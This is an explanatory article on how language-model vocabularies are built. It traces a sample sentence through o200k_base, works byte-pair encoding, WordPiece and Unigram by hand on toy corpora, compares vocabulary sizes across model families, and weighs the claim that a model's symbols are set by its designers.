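# Tokenisation in language models: which symbols designers set and which are learned from data

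## What a token is and what "pre-set" could mean

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It processes text as tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that the computer stores as a number. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it can read or write. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the input text into tokens and joins the output tokens back into text.

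The vocabulary normally exists before the model does. Some writers infer from this that a language model is confined to symbols its makers gave it, whereas a person builds categories from experience. Whether they are right depends on what "pre-set" means, which is easier to judge after following a sentence through a real model.

### One sentence, step by step

OpenAI publishes its tokenisers in a software library called tiktoken. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) uses the sample sentence "tiktoken is great!". The example below splits this sentence using o200k_base, a vocabulary named for its roughly 200,000 entries. The documentation of *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, a version of the library for the Rust programming language, lists o200k_base as the vocabulary of GPT-4o and the GPT-5 series.

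The sentence starts as 18 characters, counting the spaces. Computers store characters as bytes, units with 256 possible values, usually by following a rule called UTF-8. UTF-8 represents every character in Unicode, the international catalogue of characters, as one to four bytes. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) gives 149,813 characters for Unicode version 15.1. Plain English letters and spaces need one byte each, so the 18 characters become 18 bytes. The tokeniser then groups these into six tokens and replaces each with its number.

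| Token | Bytes | Token number |
|---|---|---|
| "t" | 116 | 83 |
| "ikt" | 105, 107, 116 | 8251 |
| "oken" | 111, 107, 101, 110 | 2488 |
| " is" | 32, 105, 115 | 382 |
| " great" | 32, 103, 114, 101, 97, 116 | 2212 |
| "!" | 33 | 0 |

Each of the two common words is a single token that includes the space before it. The library's name is rare, so it is split into three pieces that mean nothing in English, even though " token", with its leading space, has its own entry, number 6602, according to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026). Spaces and capitals make a difference, so "Run", "run" and " run" are three different tokens, as *Tokenization*, a set of university lecture slides by Sorensen and Choi, points out. The numbers are only positions in the list. The letter "t" is byte 116 and token 83, and it means nothing that 83 is closer to 0 than to 8251.

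The model uses the number 2212 only to find a row in a table, since its size means nothing. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and training sets its values. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. Their vocabulary is o200k_base with some extra tokens for formatting chats, 201,088 tokens in all, and each embedding is 2,880 numbers long. In these models, the six tokens therefore enter the network as six lists of 2,880 numbers. Each layer (there are 24 in the smaller model and 36 in the larger) transforms these lists and mixes into each one information from the tokens before it.

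What comes out at the last position is another list of 2,880 numbers; call it h. A second table holds one row, u_i, for every entry i in the vocabulary. The model multiplies h and u_i number by number and adds up the products to get a score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so all 201,088 entries get some probability, usually a tiny one, and the probabilities add up to 1. Computing these probabilities is called next-token prediction. A selection rule then either picks the most likely entry or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after sharpening or flattening them. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the network again to get the next one, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

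To turn tokens back into text, the tokeniser looks up the bytes for each number, joins them and decodes the result as UTF-8. This recovers the original text exactly, and it works for any text, including text unlike the data used to build the vocabulary. Jain (2026), in *tiktoken 0.14.0*, lists both properties among the reasons for using the scheme. But a single token may not be readable by itself. In another OpenAI example, o200k_base splits the Japanese birthday greeting お誕生日おめでとう, which has nine characters and 27 bytes, into eight tokens. One token covers two whole characters, 生日, while the three bytes of the preceding character, 誕, are split between two tokens, neither of which is a character in any script.

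### Why neither whole words nor single characters

The first difficulty with using words as tokens, though they seem more natural units than fragments like "ikt", is their number. According to Sorensen and Choi, a large English dictionary has about 470,000 words. With embeddings as long as those of the gpt-oss models, the input and output tables for this English-only list would hold about 2.7 billion adjustable numbers. OpenAI reports 1.16 billion for the tables it actually used, which is already more than 5% of the smaller model.

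The more serious difficulty is that no list of words is complete. Merriam-Webster added 690 words to its dictionary in September 2023, and no dictionary covers surnames, misspellings, chemical formulas or the variable names in computer code. A model with a vocabulary of words cannot write a word missing from that vocabulary, and can read it only as a blank. It would also have to learn "run", "runs" and "runner" as separate entries with no visible connection.

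Using single characters as tokens removes this problem. For a small teaching model, Karpathy and Turgutlu use a vocabulary of just the 65 different characters that occur in a file of Shakespeare, which is enough to write any word spelled with those characters. The drawback is that sequences are long, since 1,000 characters of Shakespeare become 1,000 tokens. Using bytes also makes sequences very long, but a vocabulary of 256 entries then covers every script in the world.

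Jain gives an average of about 4 bytes per token in practice, so a model that worked byte by byte would face sequences about four times as long. In the standard design, each position draws on every earlier position, so the number of pairs to compute grows with the square of the length, to about 16 times as many for the same text. The loop that produces an answer would also have to run about four times as often. A model can take in only a limited number of positions at once. The limit for the gpt-oss models is 131,072, which holds roughly half a million bytes of text at Jain's average but would hold a quarter as much if each position were a single byte. These figures assume the standard design with no other changes, and some newer designs are meant specifically to avoid these drawbacks.

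Using pieces of words is a compromise: frequent strings get their own entries, and the tokeniser splits everything else into shorter pieces, down to single bytes if necessary. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, describe the aim as having both few types (distinct units) and few tokens (units in the sequence). These aims conflict, because a longer list of types usually shortens the sequence but requires bigger tables and adds entries that appear too rarely for the model to learn much about them.

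Each increase in vocabulary size also tends to save fewer tokens. In OpenAI's comparison, the Japanese greeting takes 14 tokens with GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, 9 with GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000, and 8 with o200k_base. One greeting is weak evidence, and token counts depend on more than vocabulary size. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" rises from 5 tokens with the oldest of these vocabularies to 6 with the newest, because "establishment" in the middle of a word is one token in the old vocabulary and two in the new one.

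### The claim, and three questions inside it

The claim under examination is roughly that a language model works with symbols its makers gave it, while a person starts with raw sensations of light, sound and touch and forms categories from them unaided. On this view, the person's concepts are therefore about the world in a way that the model's symbols cannot be.

Serious versions of this exist. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages and set a machine counterpart beside each. Where people turn raw experience into objects, agents and possible threats, a language model has only tokenisation, which cuts a string according to a "predetermined vocabulary" and is blind to intention, tone and situation. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar line: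 people read for meaning, while models operate exclusively on numerical identifiers, and on material that people wrote in the first place. (That is right about what enters the model. One step later the identifiers have given way to embeddings, which are not arbitrary in the same sense.)

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, goes further and argues that symbols exist only because some experiencing agent has divided continuous physical reality into a finite alphabet. But Lerchner's argument is aimed at machine consciousness and would apply to any digital computer, whatever its vocabulary. The Decoder reports a narrower objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that predicting discrete tokens suits language but not a continuous world.

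The usual reference for the human half of the claim is a 1990 proposal by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad proposed that objects leave projections on our sense organs, from which we form analogue copies. We then reduce these copies to the features that distinguish one category from another. These categories give a basic set of symbols their meaning, and we combine those symbols to build the rest of language. "Unaided" is probably too strong, since even Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who stress the contrast, say that expectations and cultural schemas shape what a person perceives.

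Much of this is true of a model that handles only text. It receives no light or sound, and its vocabulary doesn't grow in ordinary use. But the phrase "symbols that its makers gave it" conflates three questions that can have different answers.

"Pre-set" could mean that people chose the symbols. That describes older symbolic AI exactly, because programmers wrote both the symbols and the rules for handling them. It describes o200k_base much less well. The entry "ikt", for example, came from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair of units in a body of text. Nobody at OpenAI chose it.

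For nearly all current models, the list of tokens was final before training began. The list is "predetermined" in that sense, but this doesn't settle who chose the tokens, since most of them may still have come from data.

The problem of grounding is how symbols get their meaning, or how they become connected to the things in the world they stand for. Harnad asked how meaningless marks could acquire meaning from other meaningless marks, and *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) likens this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The vocabulary does not settle the question. It specifies only that token 2212 consists of the bytes for " great", and whatever the model can do with " great" comes from training.

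Zimmerman and colleagues argue that patterns in which tokens occur near which others are enough for reasonably human-like language. They accept that people also ground words in their senses and that text alone cannot convey everything the senses provide. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) disputes that the senses are the answer, arguing that Harnad's own proposal fails to solve the problem he posed.

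A list of symbols and their meanings can come from different sources. A committee's standard fixes the 256 byte values and how they encode characters, but a model that reads raw bytes must still learn from data everything it knows about how they combine into words. The reverse could also happen. If a program sorted recorded sounds into groups without guidance and an engineer then labelled each group, the list would come from data and the meanings from a person.

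### Three origins for a list of symbols

The question of who chose the list has three possible answers, and people disagree about "pre-set" symbols mostly because they have different answers in mind.

- **Written by hand.** People decide on every entry. The symbols of early AI programs belong here, and so do the alphabet, the 256 bytes and the special tokens that engineers add to mark, say, the end of a document.
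- **Fitted, then frozen.** An algorithm separate from the model derives the list from a body of text, usually so as to encode that text in few tokens. The list then stays as it is while the model trains, and nothing the model learns can change it.
- **Learned jointly.** The division of text into chunks is itself part of what the network learns, so that errors in prediction can shift the boundaries.

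Most current language models have a vocabulary that is fitted to data and then frozen. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, call byte-pair encoding the de facto standard, and Pickled ML calls it the dominant technique. Some advocate learning the vocabulary and the network together, but Alqahtani and colleagues see unsolved stability and efficiency problems with this, because the network would have to learn what its units mean while the units were still changing.

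Real vocabularies usually mix symbols that people set with symbols learned from data. The gpt-oss vocabulary contains the 256 single bytes, which come from a standard, close to 200,000 longer strings that an algorithm found, and a much smaller number of chat markers that OpenAI's engineers wrote. People also made choices that shaped the algorithm's output, such as how large the vocabulary should be and which text to fit it to. But almost all the entries come from data.

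## How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a way to save disk space. Gage's *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* described it in 1994 in a magazine about the programming language C. A file is a sequence of bytes, and often some of the 256 possible byte values never occur in it. The program finds the most common pair of adjacent bytes and replaces every instance with one of the unused values. It repeats this on the shortened file until no pair is common enough to be worth replacing or no unused values remain. It puts a table of the replacements in front of the compressed data so that a second program can undo them.

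The article's own example starts with nine letters:

- ABABCABCD is the original string.
- XXCXCD is the string after X replaces AB.
- XYYD is the string after Y replaces XC.

If X stands for AB and Y stands for XC, then Y stands for ABC. Because a replacement can contain earlier replacements, the strings they represent grow quickly. Ten replacements can reduce a run of 1,024 identical bytes to a single byte. Gage, who was not concerned with language, tried the program on a file from Windows 3.1 and recommended it mainly because its decompression routine is small and fast.

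### From files to words

Two decades later, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, used the algorithm for a different purpose, to build a vocabulary of word parts for translation. Neural translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words, and missing words caused the most trouble in languages such as German that form new words freely. Among 100 rare words from their German data, the researchers found 56 compounds, 21 names, and only a few words that a competent translator could not work out from smaller parts.

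The version of byte-pair encoding in "Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" starts from characters instead of bytes and gives every joined pair a new symbol, so it never runs out of symbols. It stops after a number of joining steps, or merges, that an engineer sets in advance. The original algorithm stored its table of replacements only so that the compressed file could be decompressed. This version keeps the list of merges to apply to new text, and the compressed text is no longer needed once the list is complete.

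The body of text to which the algorithm fits a vocabulary is called the corpus. Fitting goes as follows:

1. Count how often each different word occurs in the corpus.
2. Write each word as a sequence of characters, with a mark after the last one to show where the word ends. The different symbols in use at this point are the starting vocabulary.
3. Count every pair of adjacent symbols within words. A pair in a word that occurs six times counts six times.
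4. Join the most frequent pair, A and B, into a new symbol AB. Add AB to the vocabulary, and write the merge at the end of the merge list.
5. Replace A followed by B with AB throughout the corpus.
6. Return to step 3, unless the number of merges has reached its limit.

Pairs never run from one word into the next, a restriction that the researchers introduced for speed and that has turned out to matter for other reasons. Every merge adds one entry, so the size of the result is a matter of addition, with any hand-made special tokens on top:

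vocabulary size = starting symbols + merges (+ special tokens)

### A corpus of four words

The 2016 paper includes a short program with a toy corpus, in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. With a dot (·) as the end-of-word mark, the starting vocabulary has eleven symbols: d, e, i, l, n, o, r, s, t, w and the dot. Written out in these symbols, the whole corpus is 95 symbols long. The first count of pairs gives:

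| Count | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 9 | e + s, s + t, t + · |
| 8 | w + e |
| 7 | l + o, o + w |
| 6 | n + e, e + w |
| 5 | w + · |
| 3 | w + i, i + d, d + e |
| 2 | e + r, r + · |

Three pairs tie at 9 because "newest" and "widest", which both end in "est", occur nine times in total. The program merges the first tied pair it reaches, e + s. It then recounts the pairs with "es" as a single symbol and repeats the process until it has made ten merges.

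| Merge | Pair | New entry | Count | Length of corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | es | 9 | 86 |
| 2 | es + t | est | 9 | 77 |
| 3 | est + · | est· | 9 | 68 |
| 4 | l + o | lo | 7 | 61 |
| 5 | lo + w | low | 7 | 54 |
| 6 | n + e | ne | 6 | 48 |
| 7 | ne + w | new | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | new + est· | newest· | 6 | 36 |
| 9 | low + · | low· | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | w + i | wi | 3 | 28 |

Ten merges have expanded the vocabulary from 11 symbols to 21 and shortened the corpus from 95 symbols to 28. In this example, each merge shortens the corpus by the number of times its pair occurs, so choosing the most frequent pair gives the largest reduction available at that step. The reduction falls from 9 symbols at the first merge to 3 by the tenth.

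A merge can also lower the counts of other pairs that share its letters. At first, w + e has the second-highest count, 8, but "we" never becomes an entry. The first merge uses up the second "e" in "newest", which leaves only the two occurrences of w + e in "lower".

The program would have produced "est·", "low", "newest·" and "low·" however it broke ties in the first nine merges, though the fragments along the way would have differed. The tenth entry, "wi", is arbitrary because i + d and d + est· also had a count of 3, so "id" or "dest·" could have taken its place. Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* includes a teaching program that takes the first tied pair it meets. The company also maintains widely used AI libraries, and its own tokenisation library breaks ties by internal number instead, so the two produce different vocabularies from the same corpus.

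Now take a word that the corpus does not contain, "lowest". The tokeniser writes it as single characters and goes through the merge list from the top, applying each merge wherever its pair occurs:

- l, o, w, e, s, t, · (start)
- l, o, w, es, t, · (merge 1)
- l, o, w, est, · (merge 2)
- l, o, w, est· (merge 3)
- lo, w, est· (merge 4)
- low, est· (merge 5)

The other five merges do not apply, so the result is "low" + "est·". An English speaker recognises these as an adjective and the superlative ending. No one added either piece to the list by hand. The procedure formed both from the counts of four words, without any rules about adjectives or endings. The same counts also produced "ne" and "wi", which have no such interpretation.

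The word "lower" does occur in the corpus, but it takes more symbols than "lowest". It needs four ("low", "e", "r" and the dot) because e + r occurs only twice and is not among the first ten merges. In a second toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, the four words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". There the algorithm learns "er·", so it splits "lower", now the missing word, into "low" + "er·". Which endings become units depends on which words the corpus contains and how often they occur.

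### The translation experiment of 2016

Researchers first tested the idea on a large scale in translation from English into German and Russian. They used data from a 2015 translation contest, with 4.2 million sentence pairs for German and 2.6 million for Russian. For German, they first compared several ways of dividing the text.

| Units | Length of text | Different units | Unknown units in a test text |
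|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| Hyphenation by rule | 186 million | 404,000 | 230 |
| Single characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |
| BPE, 59,500 merges | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |

Compared with whole words, BPE made the text 12% longer but cut the number of different units by more than 96%, to 63,000. This roughly matches the addition above, some 3,000 characters plus 59,500 merges. Hyphenation rules produced a longer text than BPE, with more than six times as many different units, and still left some unknowns.

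The translation systems were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one unit at a time. One baseline had a vocabulary of whole words, 300,000 in English and 500,000 in the target language, and wrote an "unknown" symbol for anything else. A stronger baseline replaced that symbol with a translation from a bilingual dictionary, or copied the source word if the dictionary had no entry. Three other systems used parts of words. One kept the 50,000 most frequent words whole and split the rest into pairs of characters. The other two used BPE, one with merges learned separately for each language and the other with merges learned jointly for both.

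The table shows two scores, both out of 100. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. The rare-word score combines the share of the reference's rare words that a system produced with the share of the system's rare words that were correct. Rare words are those outside the 50,000 most frequent in the training text. All figures are for groups of eight models working together.

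| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, Russian | Rare words, German | Rare words, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with dictionary | 24.2 | 22.8 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Character pairs | 25.3 | 24.1 | 40.5 | 27.8 |
| BPE, separate | 24.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 29.7 |
| BPE, joint | 24.7 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 29.7 |

The paper's largest gains are 1.1 BLEU for German and 1.3 for Russian. But the German gain came from character pairs. The better BPE system gained only 0.5, and Sennrich and colleagues report that single models could differ from one another by as much as 1 BLEU on their development data. The evidence for BPE is stronger on rare words, where it beat the dictionary in both languages. Rare and unseen words made up only 9 to 11% of the test texts, so even a large improvement there would barely change the overall score.

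For words that never occurred in the training text, the joint BPE system scored 18.3 in Russian against the dictionary system's 6.6, because names have to change alphabets and can't simply be copied. In German the dictionary system stayed ahead, 36.8 to 33.6. Many of the unseen German words were names, and copying a name from English is usually right.

One of the paper's examples is the translation of "health research institutes" into German, where it is a single word, "Gesundheitsforschungsinstitute". The dictionary system dropped "health". The separate BPE system wrote "Gesundheits", "forsch", "ungsinstitu" and "ten". The authors count this as correct, although "ungsinstitu" joins the end of one component to the start of the next. The network could use these pieces even though the cuts did not all fall between morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning.

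The method of segmentation has outlived the translation systems it was made for. Those networks were small by present standards, and each was trained for about a week. For Russian, an older system built on tables of phrases still scored slightly higher, at 24.3. The paper describes its choice of vocabulary size as "somewhat arbitrary".

### Back to bytes

A vocabulary that starts from characters cannot represent a character missing from the corpus. The toy corpus above contains no "a", so "tallest" would become "t", an unknown symbol, "l", "l" and "est·". Hugging Face cites this limitation as one reason many language models have been very bad with emoji.

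*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, which was designed to assign a probability to any string. Starting from every Unicode character would have made this possible, but the vocabulary would have had more than 130,000 entries before the first merge, when complete vocabularies usually had 32,000 to 64,000. GPT-2's vocabulary therefore starts from the 256 byte values, which can represent any character.

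They had also tried using bytes without merges, and those models did worse than models based on words. Merging makes the sequences short again, and it works as before except that it joins bytes. This changes little for English, whose letters are one byte each, but in Japanese the algorithm has to assemble most characters before it can assemble words. The token 生日 in o200k_base, for example, is six bytes long, so it takes five joins to build.

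GPT-2's vocabulary then adds up as follows:

256 bytes + 50,000 merges + 1 special token = 50,257

The size of the vocabulary is the number of starting bytes, plus any special tokens (such as one that marks the end of a text), plus the number of merges. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a small model-building project for Luganda, a language of Uganda. The model's vocabulary starts with 256 bytes and three special tokens, and merging continues until there are 8,192 entries, which takes 7,933 merges.

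Radford and colleagues found that byte-pair encoding created separate vocabulary entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", because common words often appear next to punctuation. They therefore prevented the algorithm from merging letters with punctuation, which is one of several hand-written rules still used with it.

*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds that the tokenisers of three recent model families, Qwen, MiniCPM5 and MiniMax, still contain exactly 256 single-byte entries each. Only the numbering of these entries differs. MiniMax uses each byte's value as its token number, while Qwen follows GPT-2's order, which begins with the exclamation mark, byte 33. OpenAI's o200k_base also uses GPT-2's order, so "!" is token 0 and "t", byte 116, is token 83.

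Token numbers in o200k_base follow the order of the merges from 256 upwards, so the 127th merge produced " is" (number 382), the 1,957th produced " great" and the 7,996th produced "ikt". The string "ikt" must have been fairly common in OpenAI's corpus to come so early in a list of about 200,000, even though it looks arbitrary.

### How long the lists are now

According to Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, most current open models either use byte-level BPE or fall back on bytes for characters that their vocabulary lacks. Over the same period vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 entries to as many as 262,000. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, collected sizes from models' published files, including these:

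| Developer | Earlier model | Entries | Later model | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 (2019) | 50,257 | gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 201,088 |
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023) | 32,000 | Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 202,048 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B (2023) | 32,000 | Ministral 3 (2025) | 131,072 |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 (2023) | 51,200 | Phi-4-mini (2025) | 200,064 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM (2023) | 102,400 | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 129,280 |
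| Alibaba | Qwen-7B (2023) | 151,936 | Qwen3.5 4B (2026) | 248,320 |
| Google | Gemma 2B (2024) | 256,000 | Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 262,144 |

These figures count rows in the model's tables, including some that are reserved or only padding, so published sizes for the same model can differ. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists gpt-oss at 200,019 entries, which is the size of o200k_base without the additions.

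The growth has not been steady either. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which came between the two Phi models in the table, dropped to 32,064 entries. Two models built for many languages, XGLM in 2021 and BLOOM in 2022, already had more than 250,000, so the recent growth is partly other developers catching up with multilingual models.

*A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measures how many tokens a longer vocabulary saves by cutting one vocabulary to several lengths and counting tokens on the same test sentences. The full vocabulary has 262,144 entries and was fitted to about a billion characters of text in some 200 languages. BPE makes its merges in a fixed order, so the first part of a long vocabulary is exactly what a shorter run would have produced. The effect of length is harder to see when comparing different companies'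 tokenisers, because their corpora and rules also differ. The figures below are relative to GPT-4o's vocabulary, whose token count is set at 100.

| Entries | English | Median of 204 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 124 | 111 |
| 131,072 | 114 | 101 |
| 196,608 | 110 | 96 |
| 262,144 | 107 | 92 |

Each row adds the same number of entries. In English, the first addition saves ten points, the second four and the third three. The savings shrink, as they did in the toy corpus, because the most frequent pairs have already been merged. The other languages gain more from the later additions, probably because early merges favour the most common language in the corpus, and this one had far more English than any other language.

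This vocabulary has 262,144 entries. Merges produced 261,824 of them and 256 are the single bytes, which leaves at most 64 for tokens written by hand.

When developers choose the total number of entries, they weigh the savings from a larger vocabulary against the larger tables it requires. Kadav and colleagues estimate that in models of around four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the output table alone makes up roughly 16% of the nominal size. Park and colleagues consider the added size negligible for models above 100 billion parameters, and they chose 196,608 entries for Solar Open. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more explicit calculation for another Korean model. A published formula suggested about 132,500 entries, but the developers chose 160,000 because they had more training data than the formula assumed and because a multiple of 128 suits the processors that run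 the model.

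## Other rules for choosing the pieces

Byte-pair encoding always joins the most frequent pair. Other rules produce different vocabularies from the same text, so the vocabulary depends on both the corpus and what the designers choose to optimise.

### WordPiece

Schuster and Nakajima introduced the rule now known as WordPiece in *Japanese and Korean voice search* (2012), four years before Sennrich and colleagues adapted BPE to translation. It works like BPE, except that at each step it joins the pair that most raises the probability a simple language model gives to the whole corpus. The process stops when the vocabulary reaches a size set by the user, or when the gain in probability becomes too small.

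Google later used WordPiece for BERT, an influential model for analysing text, but never released the program that fits the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* gives a best guess from the published literature, in which each pair gets a score:

score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

Here are some scores for the toy corpus of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest". They use plain characters and the end-of-word dot, whereas BERT's vocabulary marks pieces that continue a word.

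| Pair | Count of pair | Counts of its parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + d | 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.33 |
| l + o | 7 | 7 and 7 | 0.14 |
| s + t | 9 | 9 and 9 | 0.11 |
| e + s | 9 | 17 and 9 | 0.06 |
| w + e | 8 | 16 and 17 | 0.03 |

Under this score, the first merge is "id" rather than BPE's "es", because "i" and "d" never occur apart in this corpus, while "e" often occurs without "s" after it. The next two merges are "lo" and "st". After ten merges, with ties going to the first pair, the corpus is 46 symbols long, compared with 28 under BPE. The rare word "lower" has become a single token, while the most common word, "newest", is still split into five.

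The score is not quite the same as the likelihood, because it doesn't account for how much of the corpus a merge affects. Suppose the language model draws each token independently, with a probability equal to its share of the corpus. The natural logarithm of the likelihood then rises by 29.8 for s + t, 25.0 for l + o, 18.0 for e + s and only 13.3 for i + d, so a likelihood rule would merge s + t first. Three reasonable rules therefore give three different first merges on this four-word corpus. The name "WordPiece" also doesn't reliably identify the method. Hugging Face's own library fits its "WordPiece" vocabularies with BPE, because nobody outside Google is sure how the original worked.

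WordPiece also splits new text differently from BPE. BPE replays its merges in order, but a WordPiece tokeniser keeps only the finished vocabulary and repeatedly takes the longest entry that matches the start of what remains. How a word is split therefore depends on the method as well as the vocabulary. In one of Hugging Face's examples, longest match splits "hugs" into "hug" + "s", while replaying merges with the same vocabulary splits it into "hu" + "gs".

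### Unigram and SentencePiece

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed working in the opposite direction, by starting with too many pieces and discarding the least useful. This method, Unigram, gives each piece x_i a probability p(x_i) and treats the pieces as independent. The probability of one way of cutting a text into M pieces is then a product:

P(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2) × … × p(x_M)

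A text can usually be cut in many ways, so its total probability is the sum over all of them. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood of the corpus, where X_s is a sentence and S(X_s) is the set of possible ways to cut it:

L = Σ_s log ( Σ_{x ∈ S(X_s)} P(x) )

Fitting goes as follows:

1. Collect every single character in the corpus and a large number of frequent longer strings.
2. Use the current probabilities to work out how likely each segmentation is, count the pieces accordingly, and turn the counts into new probabilities. Repeat this to raise L.
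3. Calculate how much L would fall if each piece were missing.
4. Keep the pieces whose loss would cost most, say 80% of the list, along with all single characters.
5. Return to step 2 until the vocabulary has the desired size.

Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* works through a small corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The candidates are all strings that form part of a longer word, and their counts add up to 210. A first estimate of each probability is the candidate's count divided by 210. There are three ways to cut "pug":

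| Segmentation | Calculation | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + u + g | 17/210 × 36/210 × 20/210 | 0.0013 | 8% |
| p + ug | 17/210 × 20/210 | 0.0077 | 46% |
| pu + g | 17/210 × 20/210 | 0.0077 | 46% |

Splits into fewer, longer pieces tend to be more probable because every extra piece multiplies the probability by another small fraction. In step 2, the five occurrences of "pug" add 46% of 5, or 2.3, to each of the new counts for "ug" and "pu".

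To decide which pieces to drop, the lesson simplifies the calculation by using only the best segmentation of each word. Removing "pu" doesn't change the total loss, because "pug" and "pun" have equally probable segmentations without it. Removing "hug" raises the total loss from 169.8 to 193.3, so "hug" stays and "pu" is a good candidate for removal.

BPE and Unigram both compress text, but they measure length differently. BPE counts every token as one unit. Unigram, as Kudo explains, in effect minimises the length of an ideal code in which a piece with probability p takes −log p units, so a rare piece adds more length than a common one.

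Kudo mainly wanted to produce several segmentations of the same text. "Hello world" can be split into "Hell" + "o" + " world" or "He" + "llo" + " world", and a translation model trained on only one of these may translate the other badly. Training on randomly sampled segmentations improved translation, especially where data was scarce. Without the sampling, Unigram and BPE performed about equally well.

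Unigram is often confused with SentencePiece, which is software. Kudo and Richardson (2018) presented it in *SentencePiece* as an open-source tool that fits a vocabulary directly to raw sentences, without needing another program to split them into words first. It turns each space into a visible character (▁) and treats it like any other, so the same procedure works for English and for Japanese, which has no spaces between words. It can run either BPE or Unigram, and *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) gives Unigram as the default. Sorensen and Choi add that some people also use "SentencePiece" to mean fitting a vocabulary without first splitting the text into words.

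Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, fitted BPE, WordPiece, Unigram and several newer methods in 18 languages. They cite earlier work in which Unigram's pieces matched morphemes more closely than BPE's and gave better models, but they conclude that the ranking of these methods depends on the languages and the experimental setup.

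### Tokens longer than a word

BPE normally merges symbols only within words. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) runs ordinary BPE until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, the transition point, and then allows merges across spaces too. This second stage adds entries such as " by accident" and " in the long run", and continues up to 200,000 entries in the paper's experiments. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with BPE and 7 with SuperBPE.

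BPE compresses text less well if it is allowed to merge across spaces from the start. Its early merges then often join the end of one word to the beginning of the next, and it cannot undo them.

The average word in the researchers' test text was 4.68 bytes long, so ordinary BPE could not exceed 4.68 bytes per token, even with a vocabulary containing every word. With 200,000 entries, it reached 4.45. SuperBPE passed 4.68 with about 12,000 entries and reached 6.63 with 200,000. At that size, it needed about a third fewer tokens than ordinary BPE for the same text.

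Liu and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters on about 330 billion tokens of mostly English text, with the same vocabulary size and training compute. With the transition at 180,000 entries, SuperBPE raised the average score on 30 tests from 39.8 to 43.8 and did better on 25 of them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the score rose from 36.5 to 44.7. Once trained, the model also used 27% less computation to process the same text.

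The gains were uneven. Scores on multiple-choice tests rose by 9.7 points on average, but scores on tests that required the model to write the answer often hardly changed. TriviaQA rose from 60.6 to 61.3, and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K from 6.4 to 6.7. On OpenbookQA, one of the most improved tests, the BPE model scored 33.2, not far above the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Part of the gain may therefore come from handling the multiple-choice format better, which a larger or longer-trained BPE model might also learn to do. SuperBPE did significantly worse than BPE at predicting the last word of a passage on LAMBADA, scoring 70.6 against 77.0.

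The transition point is another number an engineer has to choose, though that may soon change. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt and Tanner, 2026) shows that a similar method, BoundlessBPE, can determine it automatically and produce nearly the same tokens. The paper's implementation learns either method's vocabulary from a gigabyte of text in about ten minutes, more than 600 times faster than before.

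### The best possible vocabulary

BPE does not necessarily find the vocabulary of a given size that encodes a text in the fewest tokens. On the toy corpus, adding only the four whole words would shorten the text to 16 symbols, one per word, while BPE's ten merges leave 28. Five of BPE's ten new entries ("es", "est", "lo", "ne" and "new") were only steps towards longer entries and do not appear in the final encoding of the corpus.

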